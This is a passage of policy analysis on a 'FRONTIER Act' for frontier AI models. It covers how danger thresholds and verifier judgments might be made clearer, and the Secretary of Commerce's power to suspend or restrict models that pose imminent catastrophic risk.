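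A danger threshold defined in words leaves room for disagreement. Under the FRONTIER Act, labs choose their own thresholds and verifiers judge whether the protection is acceptable, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One verifier might count faster medical research as a large benefit and another might not. Labs that want to hold back together need a clearer signal. A numerical threshold on one test in the common core could provide it, as long as the law treated a score over the threshold as a reason to investigate and didn't treat a lower score as proof of safety.

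The **required action** can be uniform even when the tests differ. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, renewable only after a fresh finding. The evidence could come from any verifier's test. If two labs had similar models, the Secretary could restrict both without waiting for either lab to accept the other's result. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, officials must apply them to the model first. A common method would therefore apply only when the government was about to use its strongest power, and running it would use up time left to prevent the harm.
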